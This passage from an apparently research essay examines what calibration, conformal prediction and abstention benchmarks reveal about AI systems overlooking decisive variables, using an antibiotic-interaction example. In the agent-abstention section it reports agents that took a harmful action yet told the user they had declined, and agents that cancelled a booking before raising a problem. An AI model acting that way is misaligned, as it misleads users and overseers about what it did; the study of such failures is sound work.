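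Software is a favourable case, though, because failed tests and error messages often reveal what the agent left out. The evidence on unstated requirements is more mixed. The best model on CORE-100 matched the human raters, but the best model on SaliTrap failed on nearly half of its deliberately difficult requests. Both benchmarks also include only omissions that their designers had thought of. A better test would train a model only on text from before some date and then give it problems that arose later. Lehman and colleagues similarly suggest ordering training data by date, so that models compete on tasks that are new to their culture.

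Greater capability also does not remove the risk that many copies will fail together. Lehman and colleagues point out that training usually evaluates one policy at a time, while companies deploy many copies of it. If thousands of clinics use the same system and it overlooks a drug interaction, a second opinion from another copy is unlikely to catch the mistake.

The argument from expressive power holds up best of the three versions of the objection, though only in a narrower form. A large language model can describe most of what it fails to consider, so a missing concept should rarely be the first explanation for its mistakes. But if the model approves the antibiotic without considering the other medicine, its decision is not based on a low estimated probability of an interaction. It may be very confident in the approval, and that confidence does not account for a danger the model did not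 consider.

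## What calibration can and cannot show

Researchers usually check a system's confidence by measuring its *calibration*, the agreement between its stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A drug system can be perfectly calibrated even if it has no variable for the patient's other medicines.

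### Calibration depends on the variables

Let Y equal 1 if a treatment turns out to be safe and 0 if it does not. Let X stand for the variables the system records, and f(X) for the probability of safety it gives. The system is calibrated if, for every probability *v* that it gives,

Pr(Y = 1 | f(X) = v) = v.

The best forecast available from X is the true frequency of safe outcomes among cases with the same X. A system that gives this forecast is always calibrated. The cases that receive a forecast of 90% may have different values of X, but 90% of the outcomes for each value are safe, so 90% are safe overall. This holds for any X, however much information it leaves out. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly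 calibrated, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

Studies of calibration mostly report three scores. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups forecasts into bands, measures the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect. *AUROC*, which measures only ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a system can push its ECE towards zero by giving the overall success rate every time.

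### Two systems with the same forecast

Suppose an antibiotic is harmful to the one patient in ten who takes a certain other medicine, and safe for everyone else. Safe treatment is worth +1, harm is worth −5, and withholding the antibiotic is worth 0. If the probability of safety is *p*, treatment has an expected value of p − 5(1 − p), or 6p − 5. A system should therefore treat whenever *p* is at least 5/6, about 83%.

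The first system has no medicine field. Its past records show that the antibiotic was safe for 90% of patients, with no pattern in who came to harm, so it gives every patient a 90% chance of safety. It treats everyone and scores an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 per patient. This system is uncertain about safety but unaware of the medicine that determines it.

The second system has the field and can check what a patient takes, which subtracts 0.1 from its score. Before it checks, it also gives 90%. It then treats only the nine patients in ten who don't take the medicine, so its average score per patient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

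Before checking, the two systems' forecasts are identical, with an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.5, so no score computed from them can distinguish the systems. After checking, the second system's forecasts are all 0% or 100% and all correct. Its Brier score falls to 0 and its AUROC rises to 1, but its ECE stays at 0.

If both systems then move to a hospital where half the patients take the medicine, their forecasts before checking become equally wrong:

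| Patients who take the medicine | System | Forecast before checking | ECE of that forecast | Payoff per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Without the variable | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | With the variable | 90% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | Without the variable | 90% | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 50% | With the variable | 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second system still earns something because it checks each patient and doesn't rely on its forecast.

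Tracking outcomes at the new hospital would soon expose a problem with the first system. If its 90% forecast were right, it would harm about 2 of the first 20 patients, but it would actually harm about 10. The chance of a result at least that bad under a correct forecast is about 1 in 140,000. A loss of calibration can therefore show that something relevant has changed, but not what changed, and only after patients have been harmed. If the system then corrected its forecast to 50%, it would be calibrated again, but it would withhold the antibiotic from everyone and earn 0.

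### Recent results for language models

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis. The model chose problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of resolving, and gave a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks and resolved 9 of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open at the time of the forecast. The table compares its forecasts with those of two imaginary forecasters who give every problem the same probability.

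| Forecast | Average forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 61.7% | 0.513 | 0.351 | 0.714 |
| 50% for every problem | 50% | 0.397 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10.3% for every problem | 10.3% | 0 | 0.093 | 0.5 |

Nobody could have known in advance that the model would resolve 10.3% of the problems, but a forecaster who gave every problem that probability would have been perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing among them. The model's own probabilities were much too high, but they did help with that choice. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70.

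Some of this overconfidence probably comes from selection, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly will keep many it has overrated. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. One problem it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. The calibration error would be the same whether the model had never considered that obstacle or had expected to overcome it.

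Models do better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than that baseline of 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

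A quarter of those questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models usually stated 25% confidence for these, and they were right somewhat more often than that. They handled uncertainty well, but this is little evidence about unawareness, because the question itself mentions the kiosk.

A medical experiment comes closer to the drug case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered a model's confidence by about 4.8 points, while conflicting information made no significant difference. Confidence should fall when information is missing, but a drop of that size may not change a decision. With the payoffs above, a system whose confidence fell from 90% to about 85% would remain above its threshold and would still treat.

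Calibration also varies with training and with how researchers measure confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are well calibrated when researchers sample many responses to a question and measure confidence in an answer as the share of responses that express it, whatever their wording. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the later training that turns a base model into an assistant tends to worsen calibration. They reviewed the published reports for recent models from nine families, and none included a calibration score.

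### Calibration within subgroups

A stronger test requires calibration within each of many groups of patients. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They designed it to prevent a kind of unfairness that ordinary calibration allows. For example, a lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan, which is calibrated but unfair to its reliable members. To achieve multicalibration, a designer chooses a family of groups, such as all those defined by a combination of four recorded attributes, and an algorithm adjusts the forecasts until they are approximately calibrated on every large enough group in the family.

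Multicalibration covers only groups that a computer can identify from people's data. A system without a medicine field cannot identify the patients who take the interacting medicine. If these patients are equally common at every age and every level of kidney function, the antibiotic is safe for 90% of every group the system can define, so the system's forecast of 90% for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated.

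The method can help when the missing variable is correlated with recorded ones. Suppose a fifth of patients are over 75, and 30% of them take the medicine, compared with 5% of younger patients. The overall rate is still 10%. A system calibrated for each age group forecasts a 70% chance that the antibiotic is safe for an older patient and withholds it. For younger patients the forecast is 95%, so the system treats them, for an average score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The average over all patients rises from 0.4 to 0.56, but the system now denies the antibiotic to the 70% of older patients who could safely take it. A pharmacist who saw the difference between the age groups might also ask what older patients have in common and find the missing variable.

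Subgroup calibration is much better at exposing an unused variable. If a language model receives records that list spironolactone but does not use that information, evaluators can still group the patients whose records list the drug. Checking calibration within that group would show that the model gives 90% to patients who all come to harm.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a system's forecasts into sets of possible answers that contain the truth with a chosen frequency. The researcher measures how badly the system's forecasts fitted a sample of past cases and sets a cut-off that the chosen share of those cases meets. For each new case, the set contains every answer that meets the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are inaccurate, provided the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

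With a target of 85%, the drug system without a medicine field can output the single answer "safe" for every patient. This meets the target because it is correct for the 90% of patients who do not take the medicine, but it is wrong for every patient who does. With a target of 95%, the set of answers has to contain both "safe" and "harmful" for every patient, which always includes the correct answer but does not help decide whom to treat.

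The guarantee allows this because it holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the sets may contain the truth too rarely in one subgroup and more often than necessary in another. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019), no algorithm can extend the exact guarantee to each individual without assumptions about how the data arise. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) likewise proves that the method cannot offer a nontrivial guarantee for each value of the variables the system observes. A guarantee for each value of an unobserved variable would be even harder to provide.

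The average guarantee can also fail when the mix of patients changes, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains. At the hospital where half the patients take the medicine, the answer "safe" is correct for only 50% of patients, below the target of 85%.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured such failures in eight supply-chain tasks. The classifiers learned from data recorded before February 2020, and Lee set the cut-offs with data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. On later data, prediction sets with a target of 90% contained the true label between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Standard tests detected a change in the data on all eight tasks, but the size of the detected change hardly predicted the size of the failure.

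Heavy reliance on a single feature was a better warning sign, although one classifier that showed it lost only 0.1 percentage points. The worst failures involved features such as transaction numbers, whose values rarely recur. Such failures could happen in any year, so the results do not show that an unmodelled pandemic caused them.

Some extensions deal with a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding* (Vovk and Wang, 2026) provides guarantees for predicting the effect of an intervention, but its method requires data on the confounder.

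### Disagreement among models

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Designers often treat disagreement among the models as a sign that the models lack knowledge. This works only if the models make different mistakes. A hundred copies of the first drug system, each trained on a large sample of the same records, would all give 90%.

*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates a shared mistake in a small simulation. An ensemble of neural networks was trained to fit a curve that was very wiggly on the left, where the data contained almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the wiggles in much the same way, so their disagreement there stayed low even though they were wrong, and their errors were counted as noise in the data. The cause here was a common technique for keeping networks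 simple, but a missing variable can produce the same pattern.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts, most of them obscure, from Arabic Wikipedia. When two models from different families were compared, 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both. Of the facts known to at least one, only 16% to 61% were known to both. Chance alone would produce a large overlap in unknown facts, because each model failed on 67% to 93% of the facts in each language. The observed overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would give. Even so, a second model is a poor safeguard if it usually lacks the same fact as the first.

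Disagreement is more informative when the models were trained on data from different places. Suppose one drug system was trained on data from the hospital where 10% of patients take the medicine, and another on data from the hospital where half do. Neither system has a field for the medicine. For the same recorded patient, the first gives 90% and the second 50%. If both had plenty of data, chance cannot explain the gap, so something that neither system records must differ between the hospitals. It might be the patients' medicines, how the hospitals give the antibiotic, or how they record harm.

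### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Many methods divide a system's uncertainty into two parts. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so researchers often call it irreducible. These methods usually count the effect of a missing variable as aleatoric, and people are less likely to look for the variable when the uncertainty it causes is called irreducible.

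Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show this with a standard formula. If X is what the system records and Z is what it omits, then for a patient with record *x*,

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])²].

The left side is the variance that the system treats as irreducible. The first term on the right is the variance that would remain if the system also took Z into account. The second is the average squared error from leaving Z out. In the drug case, the patient's medicines determine the outcome, so the first term is 0. The second is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09, which is the whole variance. After a million patients, the system's estimate of the 90% would be almost exact, leaving almost no epistemic uncertainty. Yet a check that costs 0.1 would remove all the uncertainty that the system treats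 as irreducible.

So the split depends on the choice of variables. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random to most people but would be predictable to someone who could measure the die's exact position and movement. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) similarly says that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, and shows two overlapping classes that become separable once the learner has a second feature. Gruber and colleagues also reject the common belief that a flexible enough neural network removes the problem, because it assumes the network receives every relevant feature.

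This affects what a system should do next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when uncertainty is aleatoric, and retrieving information or training further when it is epistemic. If the first drug system followed this advice, it would withhold the antibiotic from everyone and earn 0, although it earns 0.4 by treating and could earn 0.8 with the missing variable. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a better definition for this purpose, under which irreducible uncertainty may come from noise or from features the system has not yet observed. It studies systems that choose which features to obtain, but they can choose only among features in their data.

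A large aleatoric share can hint at a missing variable if there is independent reason to think the outcome should be predictable. A pharmacologist who believes that severe reactions always have a cause would look for one in the unexplained 10%. Without that belief, the pharmacologist could not distinguish that 10% from the randomness of a lottery.

A small aleatoric share is not reassuring either. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a property whose recorded features make a sale look almost impossible. Adding that it is a Park Avenue penthouse can bring the probability of a sale close to one half. More features reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average, but in some cases they show that the earlier prediction was overconfident.

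### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another group of methods tries to recognise inputs that differ from the training data, so that a person can look at them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the most common methods instead measure whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to apply, and others measure whether its internal features look unusual. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, because its training never required it to learn the features that set aeroplanes apart.

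In one test, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. A method based on the network's internal features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. In a larger test of 14 image models, an uncertainty threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Larger models and more varied training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

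Li and colleagues also added a class for "anything else", which resembles the catch-all hypothesis in a probability model. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. The extra class worked only for unfamiliar objects that resembled its examples.

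All these methods need some trace of the missing variable in the input, and a form without a medicine field may contain none. If the system also reads a doctor's notes, an unfamiliar drug name in them could trigger an alarm.

A language model may compute a useful signal without expressing it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. But it used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar questions, compared with 8.3% for familiar ones. Ministers in classical texts often claim ignorance before giving a detailed answer, and the model had apparently copied the habit. Six of the eight small models they tested had higher perplexity for invented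 events, and none expressed more doubt about them. These models had no training as assistants, so the result shows only that predicting text is not enough to produce honest expressions of doubt.

### Sets of probabilities

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is using a single probability distribution. It proposes *epistemic artificial intelligence*, in which models start from ignorance and reduce it with data. The models would express their remaining ignorance with *second-order* measures, such as an interval of probabilities or a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) develops this idea into working methods.

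A drug system with few records might give a range of 80% to 95% for safety instead of a single figure of 90%. At 80%, treatment has an expected payoff of −0.2, so a cautious system would withhold the antibiotic or seek more evidence, which is sensible with a small sample. But the range narrows towards 90% as records accumulate, even though they still have no field for the medicine. At the hospital where half the patients take the medicine, the range would protect them only if something other than the small sample had kept it wide.

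Manchingal and colleagues illustrate their argument with a deck of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52, but an unknown deck may have duplicates, missing cards or jokers. A set of probabilities over the 52 standard cards can represent duplicates and missing cards, because these only change how probable each card is, but it cannot represent a joker until someone adds the joker to the list of possible cards.

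The proposal has some experimental support. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, models that used second-order measures separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than Bayesian models and ensembles did. They also had high accuracy and low calibration error. But in one test the unfamiliar images were house numbers, which look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. When two patients have the same record, the model has no such difference to detect.

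A designer can also add a placeholder for the unknown variable. *Bayesian Inference for Confounding Variables and Limited Information* (2025) includes possible unobserved confounders among the hypotheses and shows that this increases uncertainty about a treatment's effect. Unlike the hypothesis "none of the above", the placeholder has a definite role in the model, so the designer can work out what it implies for the data.

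In the drug system, the placeholder could be an unrecorded factor that makes the antibiotic harmful and may be more common at some hospitals than at others. This would justify lower confidence in the system's 90% estimate at a new hospital, however many records it had from the old one. The size of the reduction would depend on the designer's guess about how much hospitals differ, and the placeholder would still not lead the system to ask about other medicines.

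## What abstention research can and cannot show

An AI system that declines the cases it would get wrong can be safe to use even if it would make many mistakes on its own, because a person can take over those cases. Researchers call declining a case *abstention*. The drug system without a medicine field would be much safer if it declined to approve the antibiotic for patients who take the interacting medicine, but something would have to make it decline for those patients and not for everyone else.

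### Answering only above a threshold

In *selective prediction*, a system computes a confidence score for each case and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces selective risk if correct answers tend to have higher scores than incorrect ones.

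The best threshold depends on how harmful an error is. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a value of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong answer and *c*, between 0 and 1, to abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* on average, so the system should answer when *p* is greater than *c*. With the drug system's payoffs, *c* is 5/6, the same threshold as before.

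This rule can reduce errors from an omitted factor only if the factor affects the score. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. A factor it leaves out makes 100 of its answers wrong, spread evenly over high and low scores. The system also makes 99 ordinary errors, mostly at low scores. The table shows what happens if the system answers only the higher-scoring half.

| | Answers all 1,000 cases | Answers the top 500 |
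|---|---|---|
| Errors from the omitted factor | 100 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Ordinary errors | 99 (9.9%) | 9 (1.8%) |
| Total error rate | 19.9% | 11.8% |

The total error rate falls by two-fifths, so abstention seems to work well. But the omitted factor still spoils one answer in ten, and no higher threshold would help. If M is the event that the factor is present, S is the score and M is statistically independent of S, then

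Pr(M | S ≥ t) = Pr(M)

for every threshold *t* that leaves some cases to answer.

A general suspicion that something is missing doesn't solve this problem. A system could lower its confidence by the same amount in every case, but that would not change which cases look safest. The drug system without a medicine field gives all patients the same forecast, so it would still treat either all of them or none.

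### Questions without an answer

Most research on abstention in language models uses questions that no one should answer as posed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets and tests 20 models on them. It counts as abstention any response that expresses uncertainty, adds a caveat or points out what is wrong with the question, even if the response also gives a partial answer. Another language model scores the responses, and its scores matched human judgements 88% of the time.

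They sort the questions into six overlapping categories. The table groups these by what a model would need in order to notice the fault.

| Where the fault can be found | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the question | Underspecified context | How much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg, with no weight given |
| In the question | Underspecified intent | A question whose answer depends on the country, with no country named |
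| In general knowledge | False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
| In general knowledge | Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem |
| In general knowledge | Subjective | A moral dilemma on which people disagree |
| Out of the model's reach | Stale | A fact that changed after the model's training |

The grouping is rough, since even the dog question requires knowing what "mg/kg" means. But in the first five categories, a model can find the fault from the question and what it already knows.

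Stale questions are different because the model has no way to learn of the change. One of the datasets marks a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024. If an office could have changed hands but didn't, a question about who holds it still counts as answerable. A model trained before October can't tell these two kinds of question apart, so it could get a perfect score only by luck. But it can learn that officeholders change and add a caveat to both. Such a model is aware of the office but uncertain who holds it now.

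None of the six categories represents an absent variable well. If a benchmark's designers had never thought of drug interactions, they would label the question about the antibiotic as answerable.

*Recall*, or how often a model abstains when it should, varied widely between datasets. It was close to perfect on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all the patient's details. The medical result is worrying, although those questions were multiple-choice, which encourages picking an option. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

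Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse in the two cases where the researchers could compare a reasoning model with the model it came from:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 0.80 | 0.43 |

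The researchers report an average drop of 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. Relative to the models' starting levels, recall fell by 30% and 39%.

They suspect that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to answer every question. A more direct test found a much smaller effect. The developers of the Tülu models released a version from each stage of training, and recall fell only from 0.53 to 0.51 and from 0.67 to 0.66 during the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also scored 0.66, about as well as most ordinary models. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

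The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. When an instruction described the kinds of question to decline, the models declined more of the questions they should have, without becoming much more likely to decline answerable ones. But whoever writes such an instruction has to know which kinds of fault to describe.

### Agents that should not act

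An agent that uses tools may discover a reason to stop only after it has started, and by then it may have done something irreversible. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other is identical except for one change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, contradictory requirements, a failing tool or conflicting evidence.

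An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the sound task and abstains in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. This scoring avoids the weakness of SaliTrap, where a model could improve its score just by rejecting more requests.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. Skill at acting did not predict skill at abstaining, since a model that completed a task was slightly less likely to abstain on its counterpart. The study tested models available by May 2026, and later ones may do better.

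Liu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish what an agent does from what it tells the user:

| Outcome when the agent should abstain | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Takes no harmful action and explains why | 59.9% |
| Takes no harmful action but doesn't clearly refuse | 17.8% |
| Carries on without refusing | 19.7% |
| Acts and then tells the user that it declined | 2.6% |

In one flight-booking task, seven models cancelled the customer's reservation before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. They would have seemed suitably cautious to anyone who read only the final message.

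In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only along the way. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen the reason in a tool's output and continued anyway. These look like failures to use available information. In the other 26%, the agent had not seen the reason, perhaps because it never thought to look, which is closer to leaving something out of consideration. But the designers put every reason where the agent could find it, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when the agent has no way to find the decisive fact.

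### Knowing that a problem has no solution

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at models that notice a fault and answer anyway. They gave five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mathematical problems made unsolvable by changes such as deleting a necessary condition. In one problem, the models had to evaluate an expression containing the symbol ⊗ without a definition of the operation. They were told to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems, depending on the model.

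Some models failed by inventing the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. Others repeated themselves until they reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that the problem might lack information.

The researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explained it correctly. This is weaker evidence, because by asking that question the researchers revealed that the problem had no answer.

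They then trained probes on the models' activations to separate solvable from unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were more than 80% accurate. But by then the models had often written about missing information, so a probe may have detected those words rather than a separate internal judgement.

In this failure, the model can state that something is missing, but that recognition does not govern its response. A model that writes "the operation is undefined" is aware of the gap, so the failure is not unawareness. It is not plain uncertainty either, because a model that is merely unsure what ⊗ means can say so and has no reason to invent a definition and present the result as the answer.

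The word "knowingly" in the title is still a little strong. The models' confidence in the answer "I don't know" was lower in the failed cases than in the successful ones. So the models may have been unsure whether the problem was unsolvable, and also too inclined to answer when unsure.

One method monitors the probe during reasoning and steers the model towards abstaining when the probe detects a problem. It raised abstention from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by one or two percentage points. This supports the view that the models had useful information they weren't using. The method would not help with a gap that leaves no trace in the activations.

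### Training models to stop

If models often identify a gap early and then reason past it, training could reward them for stopping there. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. They still wrote more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, about 1,260 tokens compared with 1,060 in the four models that the researchers later trained. In a small experiment, 83 people spent about as long on both kinds of question.

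Their reward for a response is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 5 and correctly abstains. If it stops after 8 sentences, its reward is about 0.81. If it continues for 20, the reward falls to about 0.63.

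Across the four models (4 to 8 billion parameters), abstention recall rose by 0.175 on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, so the clearer benefit of the new reward is shorter reasoning. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and the prompt warned that information might be missing. The models therefore learned to respond better to a kind of missing information they were already detecting.

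Arora and colleagues use a more general signal. They do not label any problem as too hard. A model simply earns 1 for a success, *c* for falling back on a safe option and 0 for an error. With ordinary reinforcement learning, this often went badly. One model learned to abstain on every training problem, and once it had almost no successes left to learn from, it could not recover. They therefore changed the objective to

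(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of success on a problem and p_E the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as successes disappear, which pulls the model back from abstaining on everything.

This objective differs slightly from the threshold rule. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, cannot tell in advance which attempts will work, and *c* is 0.8. Under the threshold rule it should never try, but the new objective is highest when the model tries 40% of the time, which makes it wrong 20% of the time.

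On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut one model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. So it must have abstained at least 73% of the time, and at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were correct. This is much better than guessing, but a user still couldn't rely on any single answer.

In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%. The researchers suggest that caution kept the model in winnable positions.

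The mathematics training also carried over to *AbstentionBench*. The F1 score for abstention, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were appropriate, rose from 0.472 at a low value of *c* to 0.677 at a high one. An ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590. But a model can get a good F1 score by abstaining indiscriminately. If half the questions in a test call for abstention, a model that abstains on every question scores 0.67.

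Training on outcomes can help with omitted factors because it penalises an error whatever the cause. A model could therefore learn to abstain on cases that resemble past errors, even if nobody knows why those cases went wrong. This works only if the model can detect the resemblance and the scorer counts the harm as an error. If the drug system's training records marked every approved prescription as a success, the system would learn from the same method to approve with confidence.

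### What a familiar name switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They identified *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how these influence one another. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes declining to speculate as the model's default. The model answers a factual question only when something suppresses that default.

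When a question is about a person, a familiar name can override the model's default of declining to answer. "Michael Jordan" activates features for known entities, and these inhibit the features that lead the model to decline. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place. To test this, researchers artificially activated the familiarity features, and the model answered a question about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name it would normally have declined to discuss.

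The mechanism can also misfire without any intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues link such misfires to *hallucinations*, false statements that language models present as fact. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model hasn't learned the particular fact requested. So this circuit responds to whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned the answer.

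It is an even rougher guide to whether the model has considered everything relevant. Spironolactone and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are well-known medicines. If the circuit treats drugs as it treats people, both names would push the model towards answering, whether or not it considered how the drugs interact. A newly approved drug with an unfamiliar name might trigger a refusal, but only if the name appeared in the prompt. Other models, including later versions of Claude, may work differently.

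### Reading an abstention score

A low abstention score is poor evidence of unawareness. In many of the failures in these studies, the model had already found the fault, written it down or received it from a tool, but did not act on it.

A high score on matched pairs is more informative because it rules out both a system that answers everything and one that refuses indiscriminately. It also shows that the system can detect the kinds of fault in the test and uses that information when it responds.

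However, the drug system without a medicine field could earn a perfect score by declining whenever a field is blank. Suppose evaluators gave it 100 pairs of forms, one complete and the other lacking the kidney result. It would approve every complete form and decline every incomplete one, for a paired accuracy of 100%. But it would also approve the antibiotic for a patient who takes spironolactone, because every field on that patient's form is filled in.

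Evaluators who had the patients' full medical records could test for this by comparing how often the system declines patients who take spironolactone and patients who do not. If the rates were the same, its abstention would offer no protection against the interaction. But evaluators would make that comparison only if they already suspected that spironolactone mattered.

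## What tests of missing-information detection can and cannot show

Missing-information detection requires more than abstention, because the system must notice that it cannot solve the task as stated and also work out what to ask for. The drug system would need to ask which other medicines the patient takes. A test could detect unawareness this way, but only if it doesn't reveal the missing item.

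### One missing value

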